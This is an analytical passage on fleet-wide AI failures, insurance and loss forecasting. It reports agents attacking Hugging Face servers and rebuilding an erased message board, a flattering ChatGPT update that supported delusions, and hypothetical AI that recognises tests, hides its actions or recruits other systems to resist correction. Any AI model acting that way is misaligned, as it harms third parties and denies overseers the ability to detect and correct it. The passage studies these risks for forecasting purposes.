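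OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. In a later test, it found that adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and controls could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times less likely. The number of attackers in July is therefore a poor guide to how often copies of a released model would attack, although the factor of 100 is OpenAI's own measurement.

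### Reach, recognition and recorded harm

| Case | Pattern | Copies | Trigger | Time to recognition | How it ended | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Separate failures across a fleet | One model for up to 500 million weekly users | Users' own conversations | 2 days after full release | New instructions, then a rollback | Support for delusions and destructive ideas; no count of injuries |
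| Waymo, December 2025 | Common trigger, then a cascade | About 1,500 cars, or that many stops | Power cut | Same day | Cars parked or retrieved by hand | Ambulance delayed 40 minutes; firefighters blocked |
| Baidu, March 2026 | Simultaneous failure, cause unclear | At least 100 cars | "System failure" | Same evening | Staff and officials went to the cars | Passengers stuck for up to 2 hours; collisions |
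| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Shared fault and spread through messages | About 700 agents | Impossible tasks, then a posted discovery | 9 days after the break-in began | Many agents stopped; Hugging Face blocked the rest | 41 servers and 4 private code collections |

Each of the four cases involved either at least 100 copies or a model that served millions of people, but only the ChatGPT update clearly reached a whole fleet. The 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of the agents OpenAI had launched.

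No deaths appear in the published accounts of these cases. A fatal crash in a stalled fleet would probably have been reported, but a death after a harmful conversation or a delayed ambulance could go uncounted, like deaths from hospital computer outages.

OpenAI could easily withdraw the ChatGPT update once it recognised the problem, because it hosted the model centrally. Central hosting helped less with the robotaxis, because a company can change a car's software remotely but may still have to send someone to move the car. Hugging Face ended the attack against it before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible.

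These incidents became public because they were hard to hide. ChatGPT's users complained, the cars blocked streets, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI had identified its source. A fault that made every copy of a model give slightly worse medical advice might harm more people without ever becoming known. These incidents therefore can't show how often copies fail together or how large a typical failure is.

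Companies also control much of the evidence. At a public conference with California regulators in January 2026, Waymo would not say how many of its cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that public incident data leave out records such as an agent's reasoning and browsing history.

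Wijk and colleagues did get such records, about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, but OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They had far more material than three people could read in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. They found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and said they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, so a fault that contributed to the attack could also have distorted the analysis, just as a fault in one system can also affect an identical backup.

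## Whether AI accidents should have a heavier tail than plant accidents

Few AI incidents are on record, so people who expect AI accidents to have a heavier tail than plant accidents rely mainly on an argument about how companies build and use AI.

### The argument for a heavier tail

Many organisations use copies of the same few models, so one event, such as an update, can trigger the same flaw in a very large number of copies. Each copy can also do more harm as companies let AI agents spend money, change software and operate machines. Finally, a chemical plant can release no more than its tanks contain, but an AI model has no such stock to limit the damage.

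Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) made much of this argument about weapons that would choose their own targets, which hardly existed at the time. He defined a weapon's damage potential as the harm it could do before someone corrected it, which depends on the danger of its task, its speed, ammunition and range, and how long people need to intervene. Identical weapons are likely to share any software flaw, so he advised armed forces to consider the damage potential of every weapon of that type in operation. In the worst case, large numbers of them would fire on their own side.

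In one of Scharre's examples, eight F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. The date line's location was well known, but testing had not revealed what the software would do there.

Scharre's list also points to a weakness in the last step of the argument, because it includes ammunition, which can run out. Similarly, an agent that makes payments can't spend more than the account and its credit allow, and one that runs a chemical plant can release only what the plant contains. Whatever the copies control sets the limit, which may be enormous and hard to estimate for a large fleet.

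An army at least knows how many weapons it has and what they can do. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that AI developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use them. The customers may not know about those weaknesses. Perhaps nobody can add up the damage the whole fleet could do.

*Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) recommended building AI systems from several different models, to reduce the risk from a critical error in any one of them. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, which weakens this protection.

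### Reasons to expect milder accidents

A company that hosts its own model can replace it for every customer at once, as OpenAI did with its flattering version of ChatGPT. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, list fast repair among the factors that limit shared failures. They add that developers rebuild much of the technology every few months, so old faults have less time to accumulate. But each rebuild can introduce a new fault, and withdrawing a model doesn't reverse a payment it has already made.

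Trout and colleagues also note that providers run several model families that fail in different ways, and that most application developers keep a backup ready with another provider. A backup works well if the first model stops, but helps much less if the model keeps giving plausible wrong answers, because nobody knows to switch. Trout and colleagues say plausible wrong answers are common when agents fail.

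Switching providers can cause further failures. If a provider with 30% of all traffic fails and its customers move to the others, those others receive 43% more traffic and could fail from overload, as Microsoft's email gateways did.

The best reason to expect milder accidents for now is that people use copies of the same model for such different things. A flaw in how a model calculates drug doses matters only to the copies that people ask about drugs, and most copies control little beyond the text they write. This reason is also the most likely to weaken, because companies will presumably trust agents with more as they become more capable. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the length of the tasks an agent can complete alone is doubling about every four months.

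The contrast with plants is also less sharp than the argument implies. Reactors share designs and suppliers, and at Fukushima several reactors at a single site failed together and caused immense damage.

### What insurers' decisions show

Insurers lose money if they misjudge the tail, so their decisions are some evidence about it. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using public material because they had no claims data. Several products covered ordinary errors, such as a model inventing facts, but none covered the combined losses of many insured firms after a failure at the company that supplies their model.

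Leung and colleagues argue that such a failure breaks several of the usual conditions for insurance. The losses aren't independent, the maximum loss is "unbounded in the limit", and customers wouldn't pay the necessary premium.

The first point holds only if every firm using the failed model suffers a loss at the same time, which is true of only some faults. The second holds only if the number of customers keeps growing, but on any given day that number is finite and insurers can limit what each policy pays.

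The third assumes that premiums have to cover the largest possible loss. Suppose 100,000 firms each buy $100,000 of cover, and there is a 1 in 100 chance each year that they all claim in full. The insurer needs to have $10 billion available. If investors want 8% a year for providing it, that costs $800 million a year, and expected claims add $100 million. Each firm would pay $9,000 a year, nine times its expected loss. Many firms would refuse at that price, but some might pay.

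Leung and colleagues say a supplier failure that caused widespread losses without much disruption to insurers would count against their view. The Microsoft outage of November 2026 is a partial test, although it didn't begin with an AI model. CyberCube and Marsh Re expected it to have little effect on insurers, but policy terms meant insurers didn't have to pay for many of the losses, so this is weak evidence that such failures do little harm.

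Insurance exclusions are weak evidence in the other direction. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add a standard exclusion for generative AI to their liability policies, and the insurer W. R. Berkley has filed a much broader one. An insurer may exclude a risk because it expects huge losses, because it can't estimate the losses, or because its old policies are unclear. Leung and colleagues therefore treat an exclusion as an insurer's choice, not as proof that the risk is uninsurable.

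Trout and colleagues are more optimistic. They believe that insurers could offer businesses billions of dollars of cover for AI agents by 2030 if they learn to control shared failures. (Trout and two co-authors work for a company that sells AI insurance, so they have an interest both in the risk looking serious and in its looking insurable.) They list these shared weak points:

- Three model providers account for more than 80% of deployments.
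- Three cloud companies supply roughly 60% of the computing that agents run on.
- Many agents depend on the same applications, payment platforms and protocols for connecting to tools.
- A court ruling can increase the liability of many AI developers and users at once.
- Large numbers of agents can affect one another in ways that nobody planned.

For now, insurers exclude large failures at model providers and limit policies to tens of millions of dollars. Even so, if 1,000 customers each claimed $50 million, the claims would total $50 billion, roughly the most that Trout and colleagues expect private insurance to cover. They put US losses from the CrowdStrike outage below that limit, at some tens of billions of dollars, which is several times Parametrix's estimate for the Fortune 500 alone.

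They also see signs that the tail is getting heavier. By their noisy measure, AI incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, but the worst cases became more serious. In 2022 an airline's chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025 families were suing over deaths, and a solar company was suing Google over false statements that, the company said, lost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts.

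The record loss can rise even if the tail hasn't changed. The measured number of incidents doubled each year, so it quadrupled over the period. If the tail exponent stayed at 0.7, the largest loss among four times as many incidents would typically be about seven times as large.

Insurers have previously judged a new technology well. According to Trout and colleagues, nuclear insurers expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years, and a later study found this to be about right. A government report from the same era had estimated once in 20,000 reactor-years. But the insurers estimated only how often incidents happen, not how large they are. They also employed engineers who inspected the plants, while AI insurers can't yet inspect most of what their customers depend on.

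### A model of agents in finance

Nagaraj and Lee's model of a fleet gives a lower bound on losses in the worst years. They also prove that monitoring and emergency controls can't change the probability that irreversible harm eventually happens. Only prevention can, for example by removing an agent's ability to take the action that would cause it.

The proof assumes that nobody can intercept an irreversible action once an agent begins it. Whether this is true often depends on how the system is designed. For example, a bank that holds large payments for an hour gives its staff time to stop them. The proof is a good argument for adding such delays, but it doesn't show how much irreversible harm agents could do.

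In Nagaraj and Lee's model, agents can also copy one another. If each agent becomes more likely to act when others do, losses can rise together even without a shared fault, and the effect grows if agents copy more under stress. The messages before the attack on Hugging Face had a similar effect. But Nagaraj and Lee assume how strong this copying is, and nobody has measured it for agents in banks.

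### Faults that resist correction

Unlike a programming error, some of the AI failures that people fear most would react when an engineer tried to remove them. Reed and colleagues explain that the user sets an agent's goal but the agent chooses the means, and warn that it may break free of constraints that hinder it. The agents at OpenAI that replaced their message board after it was erased are a modest example.

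Such behaviour would undermine the controls that work on ordinary software. A staged rollout depends on a faulty copy acting the same way in the first group as it will later. An AI system that could recognise a test might behave well until the rollout was complete. It might also hide what it was doing, which would delay the response, or persuade other systems to join in, which would increase the footprint.

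Nagaraj and Lee distinguish a bad update, which causes failures at a time nobody chose, from an attack, in which someone chooses the time and the target. In their model, attackers put more effort into a larger fleet if the prize grows with the fleet and the cost of an attack does not. An AI system with a harmful aim would be more like an attacker than a bad update.

Cyberattack records, though a doubtful substitute for accident records, may therefore be a better guide to this kind of failure. But most cyberattacks are the work of criminals who want money, and a criminal demanding a ransom needs a victim who can still pay. No large set of past events involves software that resisted correction in pursuit of its own aims. A forecaster should estimate that risk separately, because making the tail for ordinary faults slightly heavier would hide the lack of evidence.

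### A worked forecast

The forecast below covers only money lost through ordinary shared faults. A copy is one AI agent working for a business, and the fleet is every agent that runs one provider's model.

The inputs are judgements, partly supported by past cases. Trout and colleagues say that millions of agents are already in use. In the CrowdStrike outage, nearly every machine that loaded the file failed, while at most a few per cent of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Dividing the $5.4 billion CrowdStrike estimate by 8.5 million machines gives about $600 each, but the true average was higher because the estimate leaves out most of the machines' owners.

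Each row of the table changes one input and keeps the others at their middle values.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Loss in one failure | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a shared failure in a year | 2% | 10% | 50% | $1 billion | $20 million to $500 million |
| Footprint | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million | $100 million to $10 billion | $10 million to $1 billion |
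| Share of copies that fail | 1% | 10% | 100% | $100 million to $10 billion | $10 million to $1 billion |
| Harm per failure | $10 | $1,000 | $100,000 | $10 million to $100 billion | $1 million to $10 billion |

The chance of a shared failure affects how often losses happen but not how large they are. Harm per failure has the largest effect on size, accounting for two thirds of the variance in the logarithm of the loss if every tenfold step within each range is equally likely. This result depends on the ranges. If the failing share could be as low as 0.01%, it would matter as much as harm per failure. Still, finding out what agents control would probably improve the forecast more than counting them precisely.

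The next table combines the ranges, first with all three inputs varying independently. That allows a fleet of 100 million agents to lose $100,000 each, which is hard to believe because most agents control little. In the third column, the footprint therefore shrinks tenfold for every hundredfold increase in harm per failure. The last column gives the chance that a nuclear accident costing at least $30 million exceeds each amount, if a power law with an exponent of 0.7 holds up to that amount.

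| Loss greater than | Shared AI failure, inputs independent | Shared AI failure, more dangerous fleets smaller | Nuclear accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 50% | 50% | 9% |
| $10 billion | 26% | 13% | 1.7% |
| $100 billion | 8% | 0 | 0.3% |
| $1 trillion | 1% | 0 | 0.07% |

With independent inputs, the AI tail looks heavier than the nuclear one throughout the table. Its exponent is only about 0.3 between $1 billion and $10 billion. But the exponent is low because the input ranges are wide, which reflects how little we know about AI accidents rather than anything observed in them. If more dangerous fleets are smaller, losses between $1 billion and $10 billion are still much more likely than in a nuclear accident, but losses above $100 billion are impossible.

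Not every serious AI accident will be a shared failure. If one agent damages one plant, the plant record is the better guide. A forecaster can combine the two classes by giving shared failures a weight equal to their expected share of serious AI accidents. Perrier uses the same kind of mixture for the warehouse robot. With equal weights, the chance that a serious accident costs more than $100 billion is about 4% if the inputs are independent and 0.2% if more dangerous fleets are smaller.

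Changing the weight on shared failures from 10% to 90% raises that chance from 1.1% to 7.5% in the independent case. In the other case it lowers the chance from 0.3% to 0.03%, because only the plant accidents can be that large. The effect of the weight therefore depends on whether dangerous copies will form large fleets, which the forecaster has to decide first.

A forecaster can update the weight on shared failures as accidents happen. Suppose she starts at 50% and treats that as equivalent to having seen one shared failure and one single-site accident. If the next four serious AI accidents each involve a single site, the weight on shared failures falls to one in six. This count would probably overstate the proportion of shared failures, because a company can conceal an accident at one site more easily than a failure that affects thousands of customers.
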